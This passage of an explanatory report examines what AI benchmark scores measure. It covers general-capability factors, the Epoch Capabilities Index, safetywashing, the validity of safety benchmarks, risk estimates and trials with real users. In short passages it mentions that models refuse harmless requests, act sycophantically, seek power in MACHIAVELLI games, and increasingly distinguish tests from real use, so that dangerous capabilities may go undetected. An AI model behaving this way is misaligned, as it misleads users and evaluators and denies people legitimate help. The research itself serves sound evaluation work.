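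Hardt also warns about combining many tasks into one ranking, which he compares to an election. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks, B beats A on a third, and we rank the models by adding up their places, with the lowest total winning. A gets 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 and B gets 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, so A wins. If we add two weak models that come last on the first two tasks but fall between B and A on the third, A's total rises to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 while B's stays at 5, so B wins, although neither A nor B has changed. Averaging the scores instead of the places avoids this problem, but then the tasks with the widest spread of scores affect the ranking most.

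Hardt therefore expects rankings to carry over when the models have had comparable preparation for the task, which is a narrower claim than the slogan that rankings carry over and scores don't. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes him as believing that benchmarks are "fundamentally broken" but not beyond repair.

### Do economic benchmarks measure something different?

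Some newer benchmarks, called economic here, imitate paid work. If general ability explained every score, they would give no information beyond the academic ones. In August 2026 Zhu examined this using a 6 July copy of Artificial Analysis's public leaderboard, which covered 12 benchmarks and 421 configurations (each a model at one reasoning-effort setting). Four of the benchmarks were economic: GDPval (professional tasks), Terminal-Bench v2.1 (work at a computer's command line), and *τ*²-Bench and *τ*³-Banking (customer service with software tools). The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

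When Zhu fitted three factors, the first accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. Release date alone explained about half of the variation in the models' scores on this factor (*R*² = 0.505).

This link to time makes the general factor harder to interpret. Among children aged 5 to 12, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age, but it doesn't predict which ten-year-olds read better. Similarly, two benchmarks may correlate because developers improved both skills every year. Zhu therefore predicted each benchmark's scores from the models' release dates, subtracted the predictions, and repeated the factor analysis on what was left.

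Adjusting for release date reduced the first factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 percentage points. Before the analysis, Zhu had set 15 points as the threshold for a substantial effect, and reports the result as a failure. The 95% interval ran from a rise of about 5 points to a drop of about 33, so we can't tell from these data how much of the factor's dominance is a time trend. With one entry per model instead of one per setting, the drop was 24.1 points. The adjustment also removes real progress, because later models are better.

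Zhu then tested the validity of the economic benchmarks in two ways. The structural test was whether they formed a factor of their own after the adjustment for date. Zhu compared the data with random numbers in a table of the same shape, and kept a factor only if it captured more variation than nearly all the factors from the random data. Only one factor passed, so the economic benchmarks did not form their own. They did group together when Zhu forced the analysis to use three factors, but no rule for choosing the number of factors supported three.

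In the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. One method used only the average of the eleven scores, and another summarised them with three factors.

| Information used to predict the hidden scores | Variation explained (*R*²) |
|---|---|
| Release date and model scale | 46% |
| Average of the other scores | 77% |
| Three factors | 81% |

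The three factors did better than the average, and the 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero. So the structural test suggests that the economic benchmarks don't measure a separate ability, while the predictive test suggests that a single index misses something useful about them. Both can be true because, with only 96 configurations, a second factor has to be large to stand out from random data, but a small gain in prediction can still be detectable.

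The three factors also predicted the other eight benchmarks better on average, so the missing information isn't specific to economic work. Zhu predicted each economic benchmark from the eleven other benchmarks, which included the other three economic ones. Hiding all four at once would have been a stricter test. The advantage reversed when Zhu used methods based on decision trees, although those fitted the data less well.

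For someone choosing a model, Zhu's results suggest using a general index to make a shortlist and then looking at the benchmarks closest to the job. Such evidence ages quickly, though. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' later account of its methods, lists three of the four economic benchmarks as legacy tests, along with MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI built its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to put all models on one general scale, including those that have never taken the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method. They suppose that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

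score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases. When *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50%. If *α* is 1, the expected score is 73% for a model one unit above the difficulty, 95% at three units above, and 98% at four. A one-unit gain in capability therefore adds 23 points in the middle of the curve but only 3 near the top. Recent models score near the top on MMLU and GSM8K, so these benchmarks show little of the difference between them, and a general scale needs harder tests as well.

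The method links benchmarks through the models they have in common. If several models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, which helps to compare models tested on only one of them. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, including MMLU. Epoch AI was using 41 benchmarks by mid-2026.

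The researchers also compared the scale with time horizons to test whether it predicts anything outside these benchmarks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Scores on the scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data. Some individual benchmarks did better than the scale, but on few models, and two popular ones were less accurate than guessing the average would have been. This is good evidence that general capability is a useful summary, and a reason not to use any single benchmark as a measure of it.

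The index does less well at predicting exact scores. For benchmarks with more than 25 results, it explained 71% of the variation in scores on average. Ho and colleagues found that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Benchmarks with few results are a bigger problem, since the equation needs results to estimate their difficulty. The homework company therefore can't use an ECI value to predict how many explanations a model will get right until the company has tried some models on that job.

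Ho and colleagues write that a single number "of course" can't cleanly capture a model's capabilities, and that they used one for simplicity. On its page about the index, Epoch AI says absolute values are "meaningless by themselves" and that only comparisons between models matter. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, because doubling every *C* and *D* and halving every *α* would leave the predicted scores unchanged. Epoch AI fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

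A highly specialised model may get a low ECI even if it is excellent at its speciality, and a model whose developer optimises for popular benchmarks may get one that is too high. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model and publishes separate indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a general ECI of 155 might do as well at maths as a typical model with an ECI of 160.

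Equal gaps in score may not mean equal gaps in capability. According to Epoch, a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that the equal spacing comes from the assumptions of the statistical method, as it does with IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. The objection seems right, since a different curve could keep the models in the same order but change the relative sizes of the gaps between them. This does little to weaken the claim that one model is more capable than another, but it does weaken any claim that progress was twice as fast in one period as in another.

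Including people on the scale creates another problem. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the index to human test-takers and points out that some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for AI models. No single difficulty rating for such a benchmark is right for both groups, so a model that matches human experts on the index could still fail at tasks most people find easy.

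### What the general factor might be

The simplest explanation that doesn't involve general capability is that the general factor measures a model's size. Kearns (2025) tests this in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using 4,395 open models and 19 kinds of puzzle from BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. An ordinary factor analysis found one factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation, and models' scores on it rose with their size (*R*² = 0.474).

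Kearns's alternative, the structured capabilities model, puts size into the equation. Model *i*'s level of capability *k* becomes

*g*ᵢₖ = *w*ₖ log *n*ᵢ + *r*ᵢₖ,

where *n*ᵢ is its number of parameters, *w*ₖ says how much that capability grows with size, and *r*ᵢₖ is the part that size doesn't explain. Kearns also replaced the straight line between capability and score with an S-shaped curve that allows for guessing. In place of one dominant factor, there were now three sizeable ones. Kearns describes the first as covering simple counting, parsing and sentiment. The second involves reasoning steps and common sense, while the third involves keeping track of several things at once and appears mostly in the largest models. The thesis concludes that the general factor was an illusion produced by size.

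The results don't fully support that conclusion, because Kearns also tried the S-shaped curve without adding size:

| Version | Shares of the three largest factors |
|---|---|
| Straight line, without size | 72% and 16% for the top two |
| S-shaped curve, without size | 41%, 37% and 14% |
| S-shaped curve, with size | 41%, 36% and 14% |

The dominant factor split before Kearns accounted for size, so the change of curve seems to have caused the split. Size also left more than half of the original factor unexplained. When Kearns subtracted the effect of size from each score, the average correlation between the puzzles fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still considerable. The new method predicted hidden puzzles with a lower average error than an existing approach (1.16 against 1.47), but the difference wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.637). The thesis gives stronger evidence that the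 number and size of the factors depend on the statistical method than that general capability is only model size. Even if size fully predicted the factor, larger models might score higher because they have more general ability.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two other possibilities. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it raises performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. The correlations would look much the same in both worlds.

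The post gives weak evidence for the contingent world. The general dimension captured about half of the variation in its data, and the next largest dimension was barely distinguishable from noise. Models that scored high on this second dimension were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and very hard maths, and the top five were all Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the benefit apparently didn't spread to everything else. In August 2026, Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) still listed the reason for the correlations as an open question.

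Why benchmark scores correlate matters most for unusual tasks. If the correlations have a deeper common cause, a high score on familiar benchmarks is a good sign for a job that no developer has thought about, but if they exist only where developers have done the work, the score is weak evidence about such a job. When Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt gave all their models the same extra training, the share of variation along the main dimension rose from 69% to 85%, and that dimension was closely related to the computing power used in pretraining. This offers some support for a common cause. But by then each model had been trained for every test, so the result can't show what happens on a task that none has been trained for.

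In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators should stop trying to measure intelligence. They compare models' results on two versions of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, with their results on LMArena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Models that did better on the puzzles weren't always the ones people preferred, and they didn't reliably do well at question answering, extracting information from text, or coding.

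Their evidence is thin, since it consists of two charts and the discussion gives no correlation coefficients. LMArena voters may reward a friendly style as well as a correct answer, so a mismatch with LMArena doesn't prove that a puzzle test is useless. The finding also concerns tests designed to measure intelligence in the abstract, so it doesn't refute the correlations among more ordinary benchmarks. But it does show that scores on a test with an ambitious name may not predict anything else.

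Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality, which they define as a model's properly weighted average performance over all the tasks in its environment, *E*[*f*(*t*)], where *f*(*t*) is its performance on task *t*. This requires no claim about a hidden property called intelligence. We can say that a model does well on many kinds of task without saying why, just as we can call someone a good all-round athlete without believing in a single athletic ability. But it brings back the problem of sampling, because nobody has a list of all the tasks people give to language models or knows how much weight each should get.

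They also point out that an average can hide the kind of failure that matters most. Two models can have the same average even if one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other only on trivial ones. Users of the first model can keep difficult work for people, but users of the second will have trouble guessing when to check its output.

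## Whether benchmark scores show that a model is safe

People make two mistakes when they use benchmark scores to judge whether a model is safe to release. Some treat a capability score, such as an MMLU result, as a sign of safety. Others rely on a safety benchmark, meaning one intended to measure harmful behaviour or resistance to it, when its scores mostly reflect capability. The second mistake is harder to notice because the benchmark is labelled as a test of safety.

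### Knowing what is right and doing it

MMLU's moral scenarios test whether a model can predict people's moral judgements, not whether it will act on them. A successful con artist can predict those judgements well too. The test also gives the model no incentive to do the wrong thing.

Legal knowledge can also be used to help or harm people. One MMLU item is about a salesman injured by a buried explosive charge. A model that understands the relevant law can explain to a landowner why such a trap is a terrible idea, or advise a landowner who wants to hurt trespassers on how to avoid paying damages. Its MMLU score would be the same either way, because MMLU doesn't test how a model responds to such requests.

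In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) compared 26 chat models and found a gap between moral knowledge and behaviour. More capable models did much better on ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations (rank correlation 0.82). They did worse on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measures how much power a model seeks and how much harm it does (−0.50), although scores varied little between models. They were also more sycophantic, more often repeating the user's preferred answer (−0.67).

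Some capabilities increase the harm a model could do. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) uses multiple-choice questions to test for knowledge that could help someone carry out a biological, chemical or cyber attack. Models that do well on ordinary benchmarks also tend to answer more of these questions correctly. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

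A *low* score on dangerous knowledge can be reassuring, since a model can't pass on what it doesn't know, but a model that has the knowledge can also score low. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) put 1,000 WMDP questions to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It refused 666, and each refusal counted as a wrong answer, so its accuracy couldn't exceed 33% however much it knew. Someone who found a way around the refusals might still get the answers. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, warn that capability tests can miss abilities that a model's safety training hides. Bengio and colleagues add that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

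### How closely safety benchmarks follow capability

To find out how much safety benchmarks reflect capability, Ren and colleagues first gave each model a capabilities score. They took its results on 12 benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then calculated the first principal component, the weighted sum of these results that varies most between models:

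capabilities score of model *i* = Σ*w*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ, with Σ*w*ⱼ² = 1.

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the model's rescaled result on benchmark *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the benchmark's weight. If all 12 weights were equal, each would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every benchmark would score about 3.5. The study's chat models ranged from −7.56 for the weakest, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, to 4.85 for the strongest, Mixtral 8x22B. The score captured 71% of the variation in the chat models' results, much like the general factor in other comparisons.

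The researchers then ranked the models by each safety benchmark, reversing scales where necessary so that a higher score meant a safer model, and correlated that ranking with the capabilities score. Capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.68 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with the capabilities score at a similar level isn't clearly measuring anything different. The researchers call correlations below 0.40 low.

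| What the safety benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA, multiple-choice | 0.81 |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Hard questions for research on oversight | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | HarmBench | −0.31 |
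| Not being sycophantic | Model-written questions | −0.67 |
| Lacking dangerous biological knowledge | WMDP | −0.88 |

Ren and colleagues conclude that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied correlate closely with capability. A developer could raise its scores on these benchmarks just by training a larger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

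The figure of one half depends on what counts as a safety benchmark, and it would be smaller without GPQA and a similar reading test. GPQA is on the list because of its role in research on scalable oversight, where the goal is for human supervisors to reach the right answers, so a model's own GPQA score was never much evidence of its safety.

The low correlations are also less certain than the high ones. With 26 models, the usual approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.92 for a correlation of 0.82, but −0.07 to 0.64 for 0.33. Eight of the models belong to one family, so the real uncertainty is larger. In these models, ETHICS scores clearly correlate with capability, but Discrim-Eval scores might correlate with it moderately or not at all.

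Changing a benchmark's format can affect its correlation as much as changing its subject. TruthfulQA's correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.33 when models wrote their own answers and a grader judged only whether the answers were true. A model can do well on that measure by saying "I have no comment". When the answers also had to be informative, the correlation rose to 0.73.

### How accuracy gets into a safety score

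Calibration shows how a safety score can include capability without anyone intending it. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure, which helps users decide when to check its answers. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. For a model that always states confidence *c* and is right with probability *p*, a simple version is

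Brier score = (*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the calibration error. The second depends only on accuracy and shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. Suppose model A is right 90% of the time but assigns 80% confidence to every answer. Its score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Model B is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence to every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated, but its score is worse, at 0 + 0.24 = 0.24.

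Ren and colleagues found the same thing in real models. Calibration measured by the Brier score correlated at 0.96 with MMLU accuracy. When they measured only calibration error, the correlation was 0.20. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, where accuracy hardly changes. It misleads mainly when people use it to compare different models.

### Safety benchmarks with the same label

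Even a benchmark that has little to do with capability may not measure the kind of safety it is supposed to measure. If two benchmarks both measure bias, for example, they should rank models in roughly the same order, which is the test of convergent validity. Desai and colleagues checked this with 53 models, 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what the original papers say they measure, such as reasoning, refusal or bias. They dropped four saturated benchmarks and four on which models lost marks for the form of their answers, leaving 48.

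Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly well, but the average correlation between safety benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 lower. Among benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of harmful text, many pairs had correlations near or below zero, so a model that scores well on one test of bias may score badly on another. The gap between capability and safety benchmarks grew from 0.21 for models released before October 2024 to 0.38 for later ones.

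Desai and colleagues compare the safety benchmarks to the Apgar score, which adds up five signs of a newborn's condition. A baby can have a strong pulse and weak breathing, and both signs are worth checking. Similarly, a model might treat everyone equally when it assesses loan applications but use stereotypes when it writes stories. A benchmark for each task could be valid, but neither result would justify calling the model unbiased. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

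The way a test is marked also affects the rankings. One multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with the refusal tests in which models write a reply and another language model grades it. This is plausible, since picking the safe option from a list is different from refusing to write a phishing email. In a regression, sharing a language-model grader predicted how well two benchmarks agreed, but sharing a label didn't. However, nearly all the benchmarks with such a grader in that comparison were refusal benchmarks, so the regression can't cleanly separate the effect of the grader from that of what the benchmarks test.

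### Bias or reading comprehension?

Accuracy on BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, is probably the best-documented case of a mislabelled score. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A model that relies on stereotypes will choose John, but a model that reads carelessly may choose him too. In other items, the passage contains the answer, and the model only has to find it.

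Desai and colleagues compared how strongly BBQ accuracy correlates with reasoning benchmarks and with other bias benchmarks, ignoring the sign of each correlation. The average correlation was 0.15 higher for the reasoning benchmarks, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23. This is a fairly easy test to pass, because the bias benchmarks correlate so weakly with one another that almost anything might correlate better with BBQ. Ren and colleagues' separate figures for the two halves of BBQ make the result more convincing. Accuracy correlated with capability at 0.77 on items where the passage settles the answer and at −0.37 on ambiguous items. Averaging the halves combines a reading test with something closer to a test of bias.

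Developers still use the average BBQ score. Desai and colleagues looked at 11 major releases between April 2025 and March 2026 and found that three reported BBQ accuracy. BBQ was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Those scores are reasonable evidence that the models read short passages carefully, but much weaker evidence about how they treat different groups of people.

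### A separate safety dimension

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, reached a more encouraging result by analysing individual questions. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) uses results from 100 open models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six of reasoning and ten of safety. A standard version of the statistical model behind it is

probability of a correct answer = σ(*a*₁*θ*₁ + *a*₂*θ*₂ − *b*),

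where σ is the S-shaped curve that Epoch AI also uses for its index. The two *θ*s are a model's abilities, *b* is the question's difficulty, and each *a* says how much the question depends on one of the abilities. If *a*₁ is 2 and *a*₂ is 0, a model with even odds rises to 88% when its first ability increases by 1, and the second ability makes no difference.

The researchers didn't tell the program which benchmarks were about safety, but it still found two main dimensions, one matching the reasoning benchmarks and the other matching most of the safety ones. It found the same two each time they repeated the analysis. It also correctly predicted 79% of the answers it hadn't been given, compared with 70% for predictions that assumed a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark.

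The three studies agree about some benchmarks more than others. The last column of this table omits the minus signs that Ai2 prints before the figures for harmful requests, because the direction of such a dimension is arbitrary.

| Benchmarks | Ren and colleagues | Desai and colleagues | Ai2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 0.77 with capability on settled items, −0.37 on ambiguous ones | Closer to reasoning than to other bias tests | 0.85 with reasoning, almost no link with safety |
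| Lack of dangerous knowledge (WMDP) | −0.81 to −0.88 with capability | Its group is strongly negative with capability | −0.89 with reasoning |
| Refusing harmful requests, resisting jailbreaks | −0.28 to −0.43 with capability | Uneven agreement among refusal tests | 0.84 to 0.91 with the safety dimension |

All three find that BBQ accuracy largely tracks reasoning ability and that more capable models have more dangerous knowledge. Ren et al. and Ai2 also agree that a high capability score is a poor predictor of whether a model will refuse a harmful request. This is good evidence that some safety benchmarks measure something other than capability.

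Desai and colleagues disagree with Ai2 about whether safety is a single thing, probably mostly because they chose different benchmarks. Six of Ai2's ten safety benchmarks test whether models refuse harmful requests or resist jailbreaks, so "refusing harmful requests" would be a more accurate name for the second dimension. Desai and colleagues included many more tests of bias, ethics and privacy, and one number is unlikely to describe all of these. Ai2 says that other benchmarks could produce other dimensions.

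The choice of benchmarks doesn't explain everything, since even the refusal tests agreed unevenly in Desai and colleagues' data. Their set included a multiple-choice test and requests in several languages, which may explain some of the unevenness. Ai2 also compared benchmarks with a safety dimension calculated partly from those same benchmarks, which raises the correlations. The models it studied all came out by March 2025, so the clear separation may not hold for newer ones.

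Refusing more requests isn't always safer. In Desai and colleagues' study, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a correlation of −0.42 between scores on the two kinds of test. WildJailbreak, one of the benchmarks in Ai2's analysis, has 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless ones. If every prompt counts equally, a useless model that refuses everything scores 89%. Separate scores for harmful and harmless prompts would make the excessive refusals obvious.

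### Safety gains that come from capability

A good reply to the charge of safetywashing is that a safety gain is real even if greater capability caused it, so a score that follows capability closely can still measure something that matters for safety. Suppose a chatbot misinforms people in 4% of its answers about medicines and its successor does so in 2%. Patients benefit whether the developer used a special method or just a bigger model.

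Ren and colleagues accept part of this. They write that if a benchmark measures a real safety property and correlates with capability, the property will probably improve in more capable models. They mainly want developers to claim progress on safety only when safety improves by more than capability alone would explain, and researchers to work on problems that larger models won't solve. This advice is sensible for planning research, but it matters less to someone choosing a chatbot today, who needs to know how often the chatbot misinforms people, not why.

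A correlation across models also doesn't show what caused an improvement. Newer models are usually more capable and have often had more safety training, so capability and safety scores could rise together without one causing the other. Ren and colleagues also tested 27 base models, which haven't had that later training, and TruthfulQA and ETHICS each still correlated with capability at 0.70. Later safety training therefore can't fully explain the correlation for those two benchmarks.

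One way to look for safety gains beyond capability is to predict each model's safety score from its capabilities score and examine what is left over:

safety score = *α* + *β* × capabilities score + *r*.

If models of a certain capability usually score 60% on a truthfulness test and one of them scores 68%, its *r* is 8 points. Desai and colleagues suggest a similar adjustment for future work. This would help identify developers who do better than their models' capability predicts. But *r* leaves out any safety that comes from capability, so the 68% is still the relevant score for a user who wants the most truthful model.

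The stronger objection to treating capability gains as safety gains is that capability also brings new risks. A newer model that gives better advice about medicines may also be better at helping someone build a weapon. Ren and colleagues use their WMDP results to argue that overall risk needn't fall as models improve. A developer can truthfully report that a model is more reliable, but whether it is safer depends on how the benefits compare with the new risks, which no benchmark in these studies measures.

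### From a score to a risk

Gipiškis and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and severity. A benchmark score usually gives neither. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish between more and less severe harms, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for how they do it. The researchers describe their counts as indicative because people coded the benchmarks by hand.

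They suggest starting with how often people make each kind of request:

expected frequency of harmful replies = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries.

Their example combines Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates on a safety benchmark with figures from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column here applies their formula.

| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Harmful replies per million queries |
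|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | about 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | about 9,010 |

Yu and colleagues print different results for the last two rows, 11,500 and 1,200, which don't follow from the formula and may be in the wrong order. Their main point still holds after the correction. In the test, the model complied with sexual requests about seven times as often as with requests about self-harm, but in use it would comply with about 800 times as many sexual requests as requests about self-harm. This is only a rough estimate, because real requests may be easier or harder to refuse than the ones in the test, and people often try again after a refusal.

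Risk also depends on severity, since one reply that encourages self-harm could do more damage than thousands of sexual ones. To account for severity, Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright violations might cost a medium-sized platform running GPT-4 Turbo, a 2023 model. The model failed 0.6% of a benchmark's copyright tests. They assume that about 1% of 3.6 million queries a year are relevant attempts, that 0.2% of failures lead to legal action, and that a case costs $31,591 on average. Multiplying these gives 0.43 cases and about $14,000 a year, which they round to $10,000. Only the 0.6% failure rate comes from the benchmark. The same percentage error in any of the other numbers would change the result just as much, and they stress that the estimate is illustrative.

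Another of their examples shows how easily such an estimate can reflect how many people use a model rather than how the model behaves. They tested how chatbots respond to American teenagers in mental health scenarios, using one language model to grade the replies. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below the "good" threshold in 12.5% of cases. The estimated burden of potential harm was still about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. Dividing the burden by the number of conversations gives about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5, so the model with the larger total looks somewhat better per conversation. A parent choosing between the two would care about the figure per conversation, although the total would matter most to a public health official.

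These calculations leave out harms that nobody thought to test. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks cover only known risks with prepared triggers, such as a fixed list of jailbreaks, and that 68% consist of single exchanges. A model could pass them all and still comply with a harmful request after an hour of persuasion. They recommend treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound and adding a safety margin. That is reasonable when the test is easier than real use, but a benchmark full of aggressive jailbreaks could overstate how often ordinary users see failures.

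Yu and colleagues warn that good results can create "a false sense of security". In their catalogue, Gipiškis and colleagues count the shortcomings of a safety measure as possible sources of risk themselves. False security could be one such source, because a team that trusts a reassuring score may cancel the slower checks that would have found the problem. Gipiškis and colleagues also describe a more modest use for benchmarks. Because benchmarks are cheap to run, developers can run them often during development and bring in red teams (people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave) when the scores get worse. This works only if scores tend to be worse when red teams find more problems, which a developer can check on its own earlier models.

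## Benchmark scores against results with real users and real work

The most direct way to test whether a benchmark score predicts usefulness is to give people the model and measure what happens. Such studies are slow and expensive, so there aren't many. Most of them find that models do worse in use than in tests, but not always for the same reason.

In the homework app, the model might explain long division wrongly. It might explain it correctly to a child who asked about the wrong exercise or stopped reading halfway, which is a failure of the interaction rather than the model. Or the company might have tested it on complete word problems when children mostly send half-finished ones, so the test doesn't match how the app is used. Better training helps with the first problem but may do nothing for the other two.

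### A medical trial with the public

Bean, Payne and colleagues at Oxford ran the best-known comparison, a randomised trial published in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Its 1,298 participants, all adults in the UK, read short medical scenarios written by doctors. They had to say which conditions might explain the symptoms and what the person should do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

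The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, summarise the results:

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 95% | 56% |
| People using the models | 34% | 44% |

People who used a model did no better than the control group, and the models' scores on medical exam questions didn't predict this. The Oxford team gave the models exam questions about the same conditions, and in some cases the models scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of their users got the matching scenario right. Tests with simulated patients, played by another language model, didn't predict the failures either.

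The two columns of the table show different problems. The models alone nearly always identified a relevant condition, so almost all of the loss in that column came from adding people. But the models chose the wrong course of action 44% of the time even with complete information, and adding people lowered accuracy by only another 12 points. Better advice on whether to go to hospital would have required improving the models first, and an ordinary benchmark on that question would have been enough to show this.

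### Where the correct diagnoses went missing

Raman and colleagues used the trial's data to divide up the 61-point gap in identifying conditions. They write *R*ᴮ for performance on the benchmark and *R*ᴰ for performance in use, and treat the difference as a sum:

*R*ᴰ − *R*ᴮ = ΣΓₐ.

Each Γₐ is the change in performance when one assumption behind the benchmark no longer holds. The tests started with the benchmark's conditions, and the assumptions were then dropped one by one. The last column is the result at each step divided by the previous result.

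| Situation | Relevant condition identified | Change in points | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor writes one complete message | 95% | | |
| A patient writes one message | 83% | −12 | 87% |
| A patient has a conversation with the model | 64% | −19 | 77% |
| The patient gives the final answer | 34% | −30 | 53% |

The first two drops come from what Raman and colleagues call task assumptions, which concern the conversation, so researchers can check them by reading transcripts. The last drop comes from outcome assumptions, which concern what people do with the model's reply. A benchmark that used patients' own messages and full conversations would capture the first 31 points of the decline, but researchers have to watch people make decisions to measure the other 30.

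The largest drop comes at the last step by either measure. People settled on a relevant condition only about half as often as the models suggested one in conversation. Someone may not believe the model, or may pick the wrong condition from several that it suggests. The models were also partly at fault. In the Oxford trial, two people sent very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. A model told one of them to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

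This breakdown is useful but rough. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the split between the 12 points and the 19 depends on which assumption they drop first, and that the numbers from this one trial may not apply elsewhere. The 30 points are the remainder, so they include anything else that differed between the conversations and the trial's results.

The paper's main claim is harder to accept as worded. It says the gap arises "not from poorly designed benchmarks" but from unstated assumptions, yet by its own figures a better benchmark would account for half of the gap, and most people would call that half a design problem. The claim is more convincing for the other half, since no list of questions can show whether a worried parent will follow the advice. Developers may still be able to reduce that part of the gap, for instance by having the model end with one clear instruction, but they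 would need a trial with people to find out whether it worked.

### Exams, patient records and clinics

Raman and colleagues also describe a 2024 study by Hager and colleagues that tested open models, built on Meta's Llama 2, on the records of real hospital patients. Similar models had done well on licensing exams, but accuracy fell by up to 15% on the records. The study involved no members of the public, so users can't have caused the drop. Raman and colleagues attribute it to the incomplete, changing information that doctors work with and exam questions leave out. These models are now very old, so the size of the drop is only of historical interest.

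In a third study, Abaluck and colleagues (2026) gave language-model assistance to health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their diagnoses and the tests they had ordered, and the notes written with the model's help were viewed more favourably. But the workers became no better at directing tests to the patients who needed them. The assistance would have looked like a success if the researchers had considered only opinions of the notes, so even a study in real healthcare can mislead if it measures the wrong outcome.

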